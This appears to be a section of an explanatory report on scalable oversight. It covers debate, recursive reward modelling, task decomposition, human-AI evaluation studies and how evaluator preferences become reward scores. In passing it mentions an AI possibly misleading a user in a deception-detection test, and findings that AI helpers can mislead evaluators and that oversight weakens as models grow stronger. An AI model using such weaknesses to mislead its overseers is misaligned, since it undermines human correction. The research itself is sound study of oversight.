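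*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate outperformed a single adviser by 10% on disputed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who had the most to correct.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge cannot easily find out. Jain and colleagues tested a version of the fact-checker that used a one-round debate, and it did not improve accuracy for people who could search the web themselves.

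### Splitting a task into parts

A debate still ends in one verdict on the whole answer, which may be too large for anyone to judge. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a research programme that includes recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. For a long market report, it could work like this:

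1. People judge small tasks unaided, such as whether a quotation supports a claim. Developers fit reward models to these judgements and use them to train assistants.
2. One assistant checks the report's quotations, another recalculates its figures and a third looks for missing competitors. A person uses their findings to judge the whole report.
3. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements and trains a policy to write better reports. That policy can then help people evaluate something larger, such as a company's five-year plan.

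McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this process, and say they don't know whether it can support further steps. Recent studies with people have tested simpler forms of splitting that don't use the chain of newly trained assistants.

AI assistance worked well in a legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026). A Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests a year to rule against people who have not responded to a debt claim. The AI assistant divided each case into seven legal requirements, recommended a verdict on each, and linked it to passages in the case files. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without these recommendations. Both groups had training, the same checklist and ten minutes per case, compared with about four minutes for court staff.

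The assistant raised accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Accuracy rose most, from 78% to 88%, on the date of the last payment, which can be hard to find among many pages of records but takes seconds to confirm once found. It rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the sums requested matched the original complaint.

Other tasks are harder to divide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, pass the parts where its confidence was low to people, and combine the answers. On questions where the model had been least confident, this was more accurate than unaided people by 25 points for long reading passages and 10 points for factual searches. But accuracy fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from at most about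 30 questions, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

Splitting a question into sub-questions made no difference on three tests of spotting deception, and here Xu and colleagues could see why. When given a conversation in which an AI might be misleading someone about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

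Small errors also add up. If an evaluator judges each of a report's 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 verdicts are right only about two-thirds of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting the report is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

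### Better than trusting the model?

Evaluators can improve just by copying an AI helper that is usually right, so a useful study also reports how accurate the model is alone. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and had about 20 minutes per question to research it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The study found that the list made no significant difference, and that someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have done slightly better than either group.

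The largest of these studies is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), with 416 people and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Groups of three voted on each answer. They either had no help, saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, or saw the question split into parts by Gemini.

| Study | Help provided | Without it | With it | Model alone |
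|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Recommendations with citations | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Points to research | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | Two candidate answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
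| Shi and colleagues | Question split into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Assisted people clearly beat the model only in the first row, where the researchers had picked out sentences on which people were already better than it. This suggests dividing the work between people and AI. When Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and had people judge the rest with the help of evidence, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did no better than the more accurate of the two.

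People with AI help were more accurate on questions the model got right but less accurate on those it got wrong, a difference that matters for training and doesn't show in the averages. Where Claude Sonnet's own answer was wrong, unaided groups in Shi and colleagues' study were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups who saw its candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% when questions were split with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not establish what caused these differences. Part of the problem may be fixable, since the AI helpers could not search the web and accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with candidate answers.

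If the helper has the same blind spots as the policy, its advice will be least reliable on the mistakes evaluators most need to catch. A helper from another company may not solve this. Claude Sonnet's errors correlated more closely with Gemini's (0.60) than either model's errors did with people's (0.41).

Developers also cannot assume that today's results will hold for more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

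### When everyone agrees on the facts

Suppose a person with advanced cancer asks whether to have another round of chemotherapy. Reply P recommends it and says it usually adds a year of life. Reply Q recommends comfort care at home. Of 100 evaluators, 80 choose P. The evaluators then read an AI critique, which cites the relevant trial's finding that the treatment added only two months, and they confirm this by checking the trial.

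The developer corrects P and asks again. Now 60 evaluators choose P because they think two more months with their family would be worth the side effects, and 40 choose Q because they think the extra time would not be worth them. They all accept the same facts. Another critique, a debate or breaking the question into smaller parts could still make them think harder, but none of these can show that either group has made a factual mistake.

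The reward model still has to turn this split into scores. If the starting policy writes only these two replies, equally often, training with $\beta = 0.1$ will make it recommend chemotherapy about 98% of the time. The AI help removed a false claim from the reply, but the weight of the 40 evaluators' preferences still depended on the Bradley-Terry model and the drift penalty.

When Carro and colleagues' participants voted on a scientific claim, pooling their verdicts helped to cancel individual errors. But a vote between the corrected P and Q would show only which view of a good death is more common.

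A helper can even hide this kind of disagreement. If every evaluator reads the same critique, and most of it is about side effects and none of it is about time with family, more of them may choose Q. Their agreement rate could rise even though nobody has learned a new fact. To avoid this, a developer could use AI help to check the claims first, then ask people which of the accurate replies they prefer, without showing them a recommendation from the helper. Keeping the two sets of answers separate would let the developer handle factual mistakes as errors rather than preferences, and choose openly how to combine the preferences that remain.
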